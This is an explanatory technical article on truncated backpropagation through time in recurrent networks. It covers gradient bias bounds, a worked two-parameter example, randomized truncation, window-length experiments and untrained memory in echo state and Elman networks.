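# Truncated backpropagation through time and credit across memory boundaries

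## How a recurrent network keeps its state while the gradient is cut

Truncated backpropagation through time (truncated BPTT) trains recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one element at a time and keep an internal memory of what came before. It splits a long sequence into short stretches. The network's memory passes from each stretch to the next, but the gradient, the signal used to adjust the network, stops at the start of the stretch in which it arose. The method dates from around 1990. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the current standard for training recurrent networks in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) apply it to recurrent models of text in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*.

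### The network and its gradient

A recurrent network's memory is a list of numbers, its hidden state. At each step the network combines the state with a new input and produces the next state. Tallec and Ollivier (2017), in *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*, write this as

s(t+1) = F(x(t+1), s(t), θ)

where s(t) is the state after step t, x(t+1) is the next input, and θ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In a simple recurrent network, F multiplies the input and the old state by two tables of weights, adds the results together with a constant, and squashes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. The same θ serves at every step, so a network that reads a thousand words applies one set of weights a thousand times.

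The loss at step t, ℓ(t), measures how far the network's output is from a target, such as the next letter in a text. The total loss J is the sum of ℓ(t) over all steps. The gradient of J has one entry for each parameter, which gives the rate at which J changes as that parameter changes. Gradient descent repeatedly changes every parameter by a small amount opposite in sign to its gradient entry.

Computing the gradient is awkward because each parameter acts many times. A weight at work in step 3 changes s(3), which changes s(4), and so on to the end of the sequence. Backpropagation through time (BPTT) treats a sequence of T steps as a network of T layers with shared weights, and works backward from the last layer. It keeps a running quantity δ(t), the sensitivity of the total loss to the state at step t:

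δ(t) = δ(t+1) · ∂F/∂s + ∂ℓ(t)/∂s

The term on the right is local: it measures how the state at step t affects the loss at step t. The term before it brings in everything later. It takes the sensitivity already computed for step t+1 and multiplies it by the effect of the present state on the next one. At the final step there is nothing later, so only the local term remains. The gradient then follows by adding up over steps:

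∂J/∂θ = Σ δ(t) · ∂F/∂θ

The gradient for a parameter is a sum over time steps. Each step's term is the sensitivity of the loss to the state produced at that step, multiplied by the direct effect of the parameter on that state. The textbook chapter *Backpropagation Through Time* compares the unrolled sequence to a feedforward network that uses the same parameters at every step.

### Where the cut falls

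Truncated BPTT divides the sequence into windows of L steps and makes a single change to these equations. Whenever t is a multiple of L, that is, at the last step of each window, it drops the term that comes from later steps:

δ̂(t) = ∂ℓ(t)/∂s, if t is a multiple of L

The backward equation is unchanged at all other steps. The cut does not change the forward equation, so for given parameters the network computes the same states and losses with or without it. *Approximate Adjoint Models for Memory and Compute-Efficient Online Learning of Hybrid Models* (2026) gives the same rule for models outside language. At a boundary, the method discards the incoming sensitivity and keeps only the local term, so no sensitivity passes back to the previous window.

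A training pass runs like this:

1. Start from an initial state, often all zeros. Run the network forward over steps 1 to L and store the intermediate states.
2. Apply the backward equation from step L down to step 1, using only the losses inside the window.
3. Adjust the parameters with the resulting gradient.
4. Keep the numbers in the final state s(L), and throw away the record of how the network computed them.
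5. Begin the next window at step L+1 from those numbers, and treat them as constants.

The numbers that remain after step 4 are the carried state. A stop-gradient detaches them from the computation that produced them. It passes their values forward unchanged and blocks any gradient from going back through them. Putting a stop-gradient on the carried state is equivalent to dropping the term in the backward equation.

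Keeping the state while cutting the gradient takes one line of code. PyTorch, a neural network library, shipped a language-modelling example with a small function that separates hidden states from their history between windows. When a user asked about it in the forum thread *Repackage_hidden function in word_language_model example*, the reply was that this is general practice, because otherwise a reference to the old computation persists and the program can never free the memory. The reply did not address what the network should learn.

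### Carrying the state and resetting it

A recurrent network can keep its state when the gradient is cut, although some training schemes cut both. Sutskever's thesis, *Training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013), compares the two approaches on a sequence of 1,000 steps. The first splits it into 50 separate sequences of 20 steps and resets the state at the start of each. Sutskever considers this sensible and often workable, but it cannot capture dependencies longer than 20 steps. Truncated BPTT takes the same computation per update but carries the state across, so by step 500 the hidden state has been exposed to 500 inputs and may contain useful information about the distant ones. Sutskever writes that training can then use this information "opportunistically".

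Schiller and Müller (2026), in *Truncated backpropagation through time induces a two-sided gradient turnpike property*, distinguish precisely between two errors caused by truncation. If a window starts from a reset state, its states are wrong because they lack the past. The gradient is also incomplete, because the backward pass starts at the end of the window and omits later losses. Starting the window from the true state removes the first error but not the second.

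One scheme resets the state to zero at the start of each window, so the windows can be drawn in any order. It can also run the network over some earlier inputs before the steps that count toward the update, which gives the state time to recover. If the state is carried over instead, the windows must come in sequence, without shuffling, as Tallec and Ollivier point out. The carried state is also slightly out of date, because the parameters have changed since it was computed. Both practices are called "truncated BPTT" in the literature, but only carrying the state creates the problem of memory without credit, where the network retains information from earlier windows but the gradient doesn't reach the steps that stored it. It is therefore worth checking which practice an experiment used.

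A second choice is how to set two lengths that the simple recipe treats as one. Sutskever separates k1, the number of steps between updates, from k2, the number of steps each update backpropagates through. The windows above set both to L, so losses early in a window are backpropagated through fewer steps than later ones. With L = 20, the gradient from the loss at the last step goes back through 20 steps, while the gradient from the loss at the first step goes through only that step. Aicher, Foti and Fox (2019), in *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias*, update every K steps but backpropagate through 2K, so the gradient from every new loss goes back through at least K steps. This overlap makes the cutoff less abrupt and moves it further back, but in a long enough sequence the gradient from later losses still doesn't reach the earliest steps.

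### Origins, and the reasons for the cut

Sutskever traces the earliest use of truncated backpropagation through time (BPTT) to Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*. Elman wanted a network that would represent time through its effect on processing. His design copied each hidden unit's activation into a "context unit" through a connection with a fixed weight of 1.0, and the context units fed back into the hidden units at the next step. At each step he applied ordinary backpropagation, treating the context units as additional input. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), who worked with the same architecture, stated that it involved "no backpropagation through time". In later terms, Elman's method is truncated BPTT with a window of one step.

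Williams and Peng (1990), in *An Efficient Gradient-Based Algorithm for On-Line Training of Recurrent Network Trajectories*, call the general method a "widely used" approximation and propose a variant for networks that run continually and never return to an initial state. Full BPTT does not suit such a network because its sequence has no natural end from which to begin the backward pass. Later papers, including one by Aicher and colleagues, also cite a 1995 chapter by Ronald Williams and David Zipser as a standard source.

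The motives for truncating BPTT were to save memory and reduce the computation needed for each update. Full BPTT has to store every input and activation from the whole sequence until the backward pass has used them, while truncated BPTT stores only one window's worth. Sutskever compares computing the gradient on a 1,000-step sequence to a forward and backward pass through a 1,000-layer network, for one parameter update. Using 20-step windows takes about the same total computation over the sequence but gives 50 updates. *Empirical Results for Adjusting Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* (2025), which studies networks that imitate audio effects, also cites the infrequent updates that come with very long sequences as a reason to truncate.

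Numerical stability is another reason to truncate. A signal that travels back through 1,000 steps passes through 1,000 multiplications, which tend to make it vanish or explode. The textbook chapter also counts the short horizon as a benefit because it favours simpler and more stable models. That is reasonable unless the task depends on something that happened much earlier.

Real-time recurrent learning is an exact alternative that needs no backward pass, because it carries the required derivatives forward along with the state. But according to Sutskever, it takes |θ|/2 times as much computation as BPTT, where |θ| is the number of parameters. For a network with a million parameters, that is 500,000 times as much.

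### An example with two parameters

The effect of the cut shows up in a network small enough to work by hand. Its state is a single number h. At the first step the network writes an input into the state, and at every later step it keeps a fraction of what is there:

h(1) = b · x(1)

h(t) = a · h(t−1), for t = 2, 3, 4

The parameter b scales the input added to the state, and a sets the fraction of the previous state kept at each step. Let h(0) = 0, x(1) = 1, b = 1 and a = 0.9, with all later inputs zero. The state over the first four steps is then 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. With two-step windows, the first boundary falls between steps 2 and 3, and the state carried across it is h(2) = 0.9.

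The full formula is h(4) = a³b. Its derivative is 3a²b = 2.43 with respect to a and a³ = 0.729 with respect to b. These are the full gradients. In truncated BPTT, the second window starts from the constant 0.9, so the formula becomes h(4) = a² × 0.9. The derivative with respect to a is then 2a × 0.9 = 1.62, and the derivative with respect to b is zero because b does not appear in the formula.

| | Full BPTT | Truncated, state carried | Truncated, state reset to zero |
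|---|---|---|---|
| Value of h(4) | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Gradient of h(4) for a, which keeps | 2.43 | 1.62 | 0 |
| Gradient of h(4) for b, which writes | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |

The backward equation gives the same figures. The sensitivity of h(4) to the state is 1 at step 4 and 0.9 at step 3. It would be 0.81 at step 2 and 0.729 at step 1, but the cut makes it zero at both. The network uses a three times, at steps 2, 3 and 4, and each use contributes 0.81 to the full gradient. The cut removes the contribution from step 2, so the truncated gradient is two thirds of the full one.

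Suppose the only loss comes at step 4 and equals half the squared distance between h(4) and a target of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one full update takes a from 0.9 to 0.966 and b from 1 to 1.020, and a fresh run ends at h(4) = 0.919. One truncated update takes a to 0.944 and leaves b at 1, and a fresh run ends at h(4) = 0.841. The truncated update still helps, but only by changing a, and training could continue this way indefinitely without adjusting what the network writes.

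A loss at step 2 would still change b, but only to reduce that loss. If a smaller state would reduce it, training would lower b without accounting for the resulting harm at step 4. The second window can also affect the first, because the network uses the same parameter a at several steps. Updating a with the gradient from steps 3 and 4 also changes how the network keeps information at step 2 on the next run.

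*Training-Inference Consistent Segmented Execution for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) shows that truncated BPTT computes the exact gradient of an objective that itself contains stop-gradients at the boundaries. This doesn't make truncation harmless, because that objective changes during training. In the example it is a² × c, with c held at 0.9, but c is really the product ab, and training resets it to the new product whenever a or b changes. No fixed function of a and b has the resulting slopes, which are 2a²b in a and zero in b. If a function's slope in b is zero everywhere, the function doesn't depend on b, so its slope in a can't depend on b either.

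### Causal path and credit path

In the truncated version of the example, what the network writes at step 1 still affects the result at step 4, but no gradient from that result reaches the write.

A *causal path* is a route by which an earlier computation changes a later result when the system runs. We can test for one by changing the earlier value and checking whether the later one changes. Increasing b from 1 to 1.1 raises h(4) from 0.729 to 0.802, with or without truncation, so there is a causal path from b to h(4).

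A *credit path* is a route by which a later loss or reward changes the parameters used in an earlier computation. We can test for one by changing the later loss and checking whether the parameter update changes. Moving the target at step 4 from 1 to 2 increases the magnitude of the full gradient of the loss with respect to b from about 0.20 to about 0.93. The truncated gradient for b is zero for either target, so truncation closes that path.

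A *memory boundary* is a point where stored information passes forward but training is meant to pass no credit back. Here the boundary is between steps 2 and 3. It could also be between two sessions of an AI system that leaves itself notes.

How far back a system can use earlier input is separate from how far back credit can travel, so an experiment on one doesn't necessarily settle the other. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026), which adds a persistent state to pretrained language models, distinguishes the two explicitly. The model's context determines which earlier words are visible when it makes a prediction, while the gradient window determines how far credit can pass through the state. Its experiments backpropagate through entire episodes, so they provide evidence about whether the state retains information but don't test learning across a cut.

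Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood (2026), in *Streaming Recurrent Memory*, study the most severe truncation, where windows are one step long and the gradient is cut at every step. They point out that present feedback can train how the network uses its present state but cannot directly correct the earlier update that produced that state. They conclude that the network should not rely on such training to learn what to write to memory. Their network stores its inputs by a fixed rule and learns mainly how to read them back. In the two-parameter example, this would mean choosing b by hand. They add that one-step training can still pick up longer dependencies indirectly, because the state may happen to preserve what a later step needs.

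A recurrent network can still learn to use the past when its hidden state crosses a boundary but the gradient does not, as Elman's experiments show. In one of them, a network learned to predict the next bit in a stream of 3,000 bits, where every third bit was 1 if the two before it differed and 0 if they matched. After 600 passes through the stream, the network's error fell only at the points where prediction was possible. To predict the third bit, the network had to keep the first in its hidden state, yet the error on the third bit never passed back to the step at which the network had read and stored the first.

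## What the truncated gradient leaves out and how large the error can be

Elman's network learned to store information it needed later, but truncated BPTT does not guarantee that a network will do so. The truncated gradient differs from the full one, sometimes negligibly and sometimes by enough to move a parameter in the wrong direction.

### The missing terms

Take the loss at a single step, ℓ(t). Its full gradient is a sum over lags, where lag k means k steps before t:

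∂ℓ(t)/∂θ = Σ ∂ℓ(t)/∂s(t−k) · ∂F/∂θ, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on back to the start

The full gradient is a sum over lags k, where each term multiplies the sensitivity of the loss to the state k steps earlier by the direct effect of the parameters on that state. If the backward pass stops after lag K, it omits the terms for all lags longer than K. In a window of L steps, K ranges from 0 for the first loss to L−1 for the last. Elsayed and colleagues warn that omitting the longer paths can make learning myopic.

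The size of the missing terms depends mainly on the sensitivity, which is itself a product with one factor for each step back:

∂ℓ(t)/∂s(t−k) = ∂ℓ(t)/∂s(t) · ∂s(t)/∂s(t−1) · … · ∂s(t−k+1)/∂s(t−k)

In the two-parameter example, every factor after the first was a = 0.9, so the sensitivity at lag k shrank like 0.9^k. In a long sum whose terms shrink at that rate, the terms beyond the first 20 lags make up 12% of the total. With a factor of 0.99, they make up 82%. The same window can therefore omit far more of the gradient when a network keeps its state slightly better.

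Training gradients are noisy because each update uses only part of the data, but this noise averages out over many updates. Truncation also introduces gradient bias, the difference between the average truncated gradient and the full gradient, which does not average out.

### A bound on the bias

Aicher and colleagues worked out when the bias stays under control. Let φ(k) be the size of the sensitivity at lag k for a randomly chosen loss, and let E stand for the average over losses. They assume that beyond some lag τ the average size shrinks by at least a fixed factor β, smaller than 1, with every further step:

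E[φ(k+1)] ≤ β · E[φ(k)], for all k ≥ τ

They also assume that the direct effect of the parameters on the state never exceeds some number M. The missing part cannot be larger than the sizes of its terms added together, and from lag τ onward those sizes lie below a geometric series. Summing the series gives their Theorem 1, for K of at least τ:

bias ≤ M · E[φ(τ)] · β^(K−τ) / (1−β)

Each extra step of backpropagation multiplies this bound by β. Reducing the bound by a factor of 100 takes about 44 extra steps if β is 0.9, and about 460 if β is 0.99.

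The theorem only requires the sensitivities to shrink on average, so it covers networks that amplify their state at many individual steps. One of the paper's examples is an unstable network in which certain inputs reset the state to zero. The sensitivities grow between resets, but they still shrink on average if resets happen often enough.

Theorem 2 describes the effect on training in terms of the relative bias δ, the size of the bias divided by the size of the full gradient. If δ stays below 1 at every parameter setting that training visits, stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on random samples of the data) still approaches a point where the full gradient is zero. The theorem also assumes a smoothly changing gradient, limited noise and small enough steps. The bias multiplies the bound on the squared gradient after N updates by 1/(1−δ), which is 2 at δ = 0.5 and 10 at δ = 0.9.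 With the best fixed step size, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so making up for the bias takes 4 times as many updates at δ = 0.5 and 100 times as many at δ = 0.9.

The threshold is 1 because an error shorter than the full gradient cannot turn it by as much as 90 degrees, so a small enough descent step with the truncated gradient still reduces the loss. An error of the same length can cancel the gradient, and a longer one can reverse it.

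A parameter can get no credit even when the relative bias is below 1. In the two-parameter example, the full gradient of h(4) was 2.43 for a and 0.729 for b, and truncation reduced these to 1.62 and 0. The relative bias δ is then about 0.43, well below 1, even though b gets no credit. This is consistent with the theorem because training a alone can bring the loss in that example to zero.

If the sensitivities grow with lag, Theorem 1 sets no limit on the bias, and ordinary training does nothing to keep the parameters where the assumption holds. In such cases, Aicher and colleagues use the longest practical window and assume that training will end near a solution where the sensitivities shrink again. In their high-dimensional networks without regularization (penalties or random dropout that restrain the weights), the estimates of β were often near or above 1, which would have required impractically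 long windows. They found that a few directions in the state faded slowly while most faded quickly, and suggested ignoring the slow ones that barely affect the parameter gradient.

If gradients shrink quickly as they propagate back through time, as assumed, truncation is nearly harmless. But even the full gradient then carries little information about distant steps, so the network has trouble learning long dependencies with or without truncation.

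### Choosing the window during training

The bound can be used to choose the window length from a tolerable bias. In the adaptive method of Aicher and colleagues, the user sets a target for δ. Once per pass through the data, the algorithm runs a long backward pass on a small sample and estimates β by fitting a line to the logarithm of the average sensitivity over the last tenth of the lags. It then picks the shortest K whose estimated relative bias is below the target.

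They tested this on a copying task. The network reads 10 random symbols from an alphabet of six, then a recall signal and nine blanks. The correct output is 10 blanks followed by the original 10 symbols, so the network must retain each symbol for 10 steps. The score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the network is choosing between. A perfect score is 1, and a network that got the blanks right but guessed the symbols at random would score about 2.45.

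| Truncation length K | Test perplexity, 10 symbols | Test perplexity, 5 to 10 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 1.04 | 1.39 |
| 15 | 1.04 | 1.37 |
| 30 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
| Adaptive, δ = 0.1 | 1.03 | 1.29 |

With K = 5 the network never learned to reproduce the symbols accurately. The failure was only partial, perhaps because the windows overlapped and the gradients from a few losses just reached the step that read the symbol. The network did learn to with K = 30, but it needed many more passes through the data than with K = 10 or 15, since longer windows mean fewer updates per pass.

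In the adaptive runs, the required window also grew during training. Early on, sensitivities faded quickly and a short window sufficed. As the network learned to retain the symbols, the distant terms grew, and the relative bias of the fixed windows rose with them before levelling off. A window that looks adequate at the start of training may therefore be too short later.

Results on ordinary text were less clear. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, test perplexity fell from 136.5 with K = 10 to 127.2 with K = 50 and 124.0 with K = 300, so about three quarters of the gain came from the first 40 extra steps. The best adaptive run reached 121.7. On the Penn Treebank, a smaller corpus, the printed perplexity rises from 99.9 with K = 10 to 161.2 with K = 300, and the best adaptive run reached 87.2. But according to the commentary on the same experiment, larger K gave lower perplexity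 after more passes. Because the figures and the commentary disagree, the Penn Treebank result is weak evidence about which fixed window is best.

### Recent measurements of window length

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 compare window lengths, and their results are more consistent for the gradient than for the trained network. Schiller and Müller prove that if the network forgets exponentially, the gradient error decays exponentially with distance from both ends of a window. They checked this with a 16-unit network on a standard benchmark in which a model has to reproduce the measured output of a physical system. Adding 40 steps of context on each side of the steps used for the update cut the median gradient error from 1.33 to 0.012. Their windows start from a zero state, so these figures include error from both the missing past and the cut gradient.

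The trained networks improved less smoothly. With no added context, test error after 5,000 updates was 1.58 times that of full BPTT. It was 1.51 times with 10 steps of context on each side, 2.25 times with 20, and 1.12 times with 40. Schiller and Müller attribute the higher error at 20 steps to the randomness of a short training run. At 40 steps, training still took less than a fifth as long as full BPTT.

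The audio study *Empirical Results for Adjusting Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* is larger, with 570 training runs on each of two datasets. Its networks imitate a compressor, a device that turns down loud passages and then recovers slowly. The experimenters set the recovery time to its maximum to create long dependencies. Windows ranged from 4,096 to 32,768 audio samples, or about 0.09 to 0.74 seconds. Longer windows consistently improved accuracy. Carrying the state through two or three windows before a reset usually helped too, although a single window sometimes did better.

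A short window's gradient is more biased because it misses more credit, and noisier because the window contains less data. Either difference could contribute to the gain from longer windows. In preliminary tests, the shortest windows had notably high losses, and quadrupling the batch size (the number of sequences behind each update) brought the results closer to those of longer windows. An experiment that changes only the window length can't separate the two effects.

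Longer windows can increase the error. *Immediate Derivatives Suffice for Online Recurrent Adaptation* (2026) trained networks with one-step windows, then changed the data and continued training with windows of 1, 4, 16 or 64 steps. On the Lorenz system, a simple chaotic model of atmospheric convection, the error was about a third of the one-step error with 4 steps and 12 times the one-step error with 64. On a sine wave, 4 steps halved the error and 64 nearly tripled it. The comparison may favour short windows because every network had first trained with one-step windows. But it shows that including more of the true gradient doesn't always help a network that must adapt as new data arrive.

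*Approximate Adjoint Models for Memory and Compute-Efficient Online Learning of Hybrid Models* offers a possible clue, also from the Lorenz system, where a small network corrects a faulty physical model. Before training, the truncated and exact gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). After training, the similarity fell sharply for long runs and short windows, because the corrected model had become chaotic and small changes grew from step to step. Yet networks trained with windows of 2, 4 or 6 steps reached losses comparable to those of networks trained on the exact gradient. Those training runs were only 12 steps long, which limits how much truncation could remove from the gradient.

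The clearest separation between gradient error and training cost comes from Merin (2026), in *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?* Looped transformers are language models that run one block of layers several times over. Developers often backpropagate through only the last k loops, which is truncation in depth instead of time and obeys the same algebra. Merin measured the relative size of the lost gradient:

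- On a small model that Merin had converted to loop, keeping 4 of 8 loops lost 1.5%.
- On Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, keeping 8 of 32 loops lost 36%.
- On Ouro, where the backward signal grows from loop to loop, keeping 2 of 4 loops lost 81%.

Ouro is a working network that violates the geometric assumption, although Merin did not train it with truncation. Merin did train Parcae-140m that way, and keeping one loop of 32 removed about 80% of the gradient but only 22% of the benefit of training the loop. In a small test on two new models, the amount of gradient removed predicted how much of that benefit was lost no better than Parcae's result at the same k did.

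After seeing the results, Merin attributed them to Adam, a common optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. Adam would therefore largely correct for truncation that only shrinks the gradient, so truncation would do more harm when it changes the gradient's direction. If this is right, the size of the error alone is a poor guide to the harm.

### When early and late effects have opposite signs

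Tallec and Ollivier tested truncated BPTT on a task where the truncated gradient's direction is badly wrong. The task comes from their earlier paper *Unbiased Online Recurrent Optimization* (2017), and they compare it to setting the daily dose of a drug whose effect changes after various delays.

The system is a row of 23 units with one parameter, θ. At each step, every unit keeps half its value and adds half the value of its right-hand neighbour. The 10 units on the left also receive +θ, and the 13 on the right receive −θ. The loss is half the squared difference between the leftmost unit's value and a target of 1. Signals move left by at most one place per step, so the positive inputs reach the leftmost unit before the negative ones.

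Once the row has settled, each unit equals its right-hand neighbour plus 2θ if its input is positive, or minus 2θ if its input is negative. Adding these terms from the right end gives the leftmost unit a settled value of 2(10 − 13)θ = −6θ. The true derivative of this value with respect to θ is −6, and the best value of θ is −1/6.

Tallec and Ollivier report how training went but not the truncated derivatives, which can be calculated from their equations. Inputs from j steps back reach the leftmost unit from the nearest j+1 units, with weights that add up to 1. For lags 0 to 9, all those units are positive, so each lag contributes exactly +1 to the derivative. Truncating the gradient to these ten lags therefore gives a derivative of +10, while the true derivative is −6.

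Looking somewhat further back makes matters worse. The derivative climbs to about +16.5 at 20 lags, before the negative inputs begin to outweigh the positive ones, and turns negative only at about 41 lags. Even a 41-step window would be far too short, because most losses in it have fewer lags than that. A contribution at lag j is absent from the first j losses of each window. Averaged over a window long enough for the slowest signals to arrive, and assuming that the leftmost unit is equally far from its target at every step, the derivative comes to

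−6 + 658/L

which is negative only if L is above roughly 110.

| Window length L | Average derivative (true value −6) | Training result in Tallec and Ollivier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +5.5 | Diverges |
| 20 | +10.0 | Not tested |
| 100 | +0.6 | Diverges |
| 200 | −2.7 | Converges |

The arithmetic fits all three runs and agrees with the threshold in Theorem 2, since the relative bias is about 110/L, or 1.1 for the 100-step window and 0.55 for the 200-step one. A window of 100 steps is more than four times the length of the row, so it would have counted as safe under a rule of thumb based on how long signals take to cross the system.

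Training diverges because the truncated gradient has the wrong sign. If θ starts at 0, the leftmost unit stays at 0, below its target, so the truncated update increases θ. This raises the unit for a while, but then the negative inputs arrive and it settles lower than before. In the next window the unit is further below its target, so the update increases θ again. Tallec and Ollivier stress that a smaller learning rate doesn't prevent this, since it only shortens the steps in the wrong direction.

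### Random windows that are right on average

Their remedy is to cut at random and compensate for the cuts. At each step of the backward pass, their method, called ARTBP, truncates with probability c. When it doesn't truncate, it multiplies the incoming sensitivity by 1/(1−c):

δ̃(t) = ∂ℓ(t)/∂s, with probability c

δ̃(t) = [1/(1−c)] · δ̃(t+1) · ∂F/∂s + ∂ℓ(t)/∂s, with probability 1−c

The later term has weight 0 a fraction c of the time and weight 1/(1−c) otherwise. Its average weight is c × 0 + (1−c) × 1/(1−c) = 1, the same as in full BPTT. At the last step of the sequence there is nothing to cut, so the sensitivity is exact. If the estimate at step t+1 is right on average, so is the one at step t, and by induction the estimates are right on average at every step back to the first. This holds for any cut probabilities below 1, even if they change from step to step. Random lengths without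 the 1/(1−c) factors would still give a biased gradient, because terms with short lags would be kept more often than terms with long ones.

The gradient estimates are noisy. In the two-parameter example, the full gradient of h(4) with respect to b is 0.729, and it has to pass back through three transitions. With c = 1/2, it gets through all three with probability 1/8, and the factors then multiply it by 8. The estimate for b is therefore 5.83 with probability 1/8 and 0 otherwise. These estimates average to 0.729, but none is close to it.

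If the probability c of a cut is constant, the product of the factors grows exponentially with the length of the window. Tallec and Ollivier lower this probability as the window gets longer, so that the product grows only as a power of the length. On the influence task, their method converged in all five runs with an average window of about 16 steps, far below the 110 that fixed windows need. A fixed 200-step window converged faster, which they attribute to the task being deterministic.

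On real text, the gain from random windows was small. Networks learned to predict the next character of the Penn Treebank, using either fixed windows of 50 steps or random ones averaging 50. Test error was 1.40 bits per character with random windows and 1.43 with fixed ones (lower is better). If random windows helped by following the training loss more faithfully, they would be expected to do better on the training data too, but fixed windows did slightly better there. The noise from random windows may instead have helped by reducing overfitting. Both test results were worse than the 1.26 to 1.38 that others had reported for similar networks.

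Other methods avoid windows altogether. Real-time recurrent learning is exact, but it takes on the order of n⁴ operations per step for a layer of n units (*Massive Redundancy in Gradient Transport Enables Sparse Online Learning*, 2026), so doubling the layer multiplies the work by 16. *Learning Long-Range Dependencies with Temporal Predictive Coding* (2026) notes that large dense networks rarely use it for this reason. Unbiased Online Recurrent Optimization (UORO) replaces that method's large table of derivatives with the product of two vectors. *A Unified Framework of Online Learning Algorithms for Training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) explains how random signs make the errors cancel on average. UORO converges on the influence task, but its noise means it needs smaller learning rates than truncated BPTT. Cooijmans and Martens propose ways to reduce that noise in *On the Variance of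 Unbiased Online Recurrent Optimization* (2019). A network can also learn to predict the missing gradient.

### A missing incentive and a wrong one

In the two-parameter example, truncation leaves b untrained. In the influence task, θ acts on both sides of the cut, but the truncated gradient includes mainly θ's early effects. These have the opposite sign to its long-run effect, so more training moves θ further from its best value.

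In the two-parameter example, adding a small loss before the boundary changes the truncated gradient for b from zero to a value with the wrong sign. Suppose we penalize large values in the state by adding a loss of 0.05 · h(2)² at step 2. Its gradient for b is +0.081, while the loss at step 4, with its target of 1, has a gradient for b of −0.198. The full gradient is their sum, −0.117, so full BPTT increases b and the network writes a stronger signal. Truncated BPTT keeps only the +0.081 and decreases b, even though a small increase in b would lower the loss at step 4 by more than it raises the loss at step 2.

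## When a network remembers across windows without being credited for it

A recurrent network keeps some trace of its past even before training, and training on short windows can strengthen or erase that trace.

### Memory before training

When an Elman network with random weights reads two sequences that begin with different letters and then continue identically, its states at the second step differ even though the inputs match, because the context units hold copies of two different first states. The difference passes to the third step in the same way. This memory needs no training, because the network computes each state partly from the one before.

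The trace fades, however. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, measured how quickly untrained networks settle when the same input repeats. The state stopped changing, to two decimal places, after an average of 3 steps with 3 hidden units and 8 steps with 15. A settled state normally depends only on the repeated input, so it no longer carries information about earlier inputs.

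Echo state networks are the extreme case of untrained memory. A designer gives a large recurrent network random weights and never changes them. Training adjusts only the readout, the weights that combine the units' activations into an output. According to *Echo State Networks and Reservoir Computing*, a page from Herbert Jaeger's research group, several people in neuroscience and AI proposed the idea independently in the 1990s. Lukoševičius and Jaeger (2009), in *Reservoir Computing Approaches to Recurrent Neural Network Training*, report that such networks outperformed fully trained recurrent networks of the time on many tasks.

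Jaeger (2012), in *Long Short-Term Memory in Echo State Networks*, tried them on tasks designed to require long memory. In the addition task, the network reads at least 10,000 random numbers, two of which carry a marker. Both marked numbers come in the first half of the sequence, and at the end the network must output their average. Jaeger used 100 units with the update

x(n+1) = (1−α) · x(n) + α · tanh(W · x(n) + V · u(n+1))

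where x is the state, u is the input, and W and V are fixed random weights. With α = 0.001, each step keeps 99.9% of the old state and mixes in 0.1% of a new value. Jaeger generated 100 such networks and tested each on 1,000 sequences. The largest error was 0.0034, well under the 0.04 that counted as a failure. Another task, which asked whether two marked bits differed, also proved easy over 1,000 steps.

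Such long memory is fragile. In the addition task, the readout weights had an average size of 1.6 billion, so a disturbance of one billionth in a single unit would typically shift the output by more than 1. Jaeger chose α, the network size and two other settings by hand after seeing how trial networks performed. No gradient reached the recurrent weights, but this tuning acted as an outer loop that favoured settings under which the state faded slowly enough for the task.

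### Building up context one letter at a time

Training on one-step gradients can teach a network to use more of its past. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained Elman networks to predict the next letter in strings from the Reber grammar, a small diagram of nodes joined by lettered arrows. A path from the start node to the end node spells out a string. Each letter appears in two places in the diagram and has different successors in each, so the network needs more than the current letter to predict the next one.

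After training on 60,000 strings, a network with 3 hidden units accepted all 20,000 grammatical test strings. Given 130,000 random strings, it accepted exactly the 260 that were grammatical.

In a harder version, a 15-unit network trained on 21 strings of at most eight letters. The length limit made some predictions depend on the whole string so far. After TSSXXV the next letter could be P or V, but after TSSSXXV it could only be V. The network learned this distinction even though the extra S came several letters earlier and the gradient covered only one step.

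The network learned such dependencies in stages. At first the hidden states kept changing as the weights changed, so the context units were of little use and the network relied on the current letter. Once each letter produced a stable hidden state, the context units held a reliable code for the previous letter, which one-step training could use. The hidden state then reflected two letters, and copying it into the context units gave the network information about three letters at the next step.

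Servan-Schreiber and colleagues tested a network every 50 passes through its training strings, comparing its predictions to the best ones possible from the last letter, the last two, and so on up to six. As training went on, the network's predictions most closely matched those based on longer and longer contexts. In these strings, though, the information the network had to keep was relevant at every step.

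### Carrying a letter across a clause

To separate storage from immediate use, they built strings whose first and last letters were always the same, either T or P. A clause generated by a shortened Reber grammar came between them, and the possible clauses were the same for T and P. To predict the last letter, the network had to remember the first one across the clause.

In the symmetrical version, every choice inside the clause had a probability of 0.5 whatever the first letter was, so remembering that letter helped only with the last prediction. A 15-unit network trained on 900,000 of these strings, which averaged 6.5 letters, and was then tested on 20,000 strings. A test counted as a hit if the correct letter received at least 60% of the total output activation, an error if the wrong letter did, and a miss if neither did. The network scored 75% hits, 6.3% errors and 18.7% misses, and did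 best when the clause had three or four letters.

In the asymmetrical version, the first letter slightly changed the probabilities inside the clause. One of the arrows marked X had a probability of 0.8 after an initial T, and one of the arrows marked P had that probability after an initial P. A network of the same size was trained on these strings and scored 100% hits when tested on symmetrical ones, where the clause gave no clue to the first letter.

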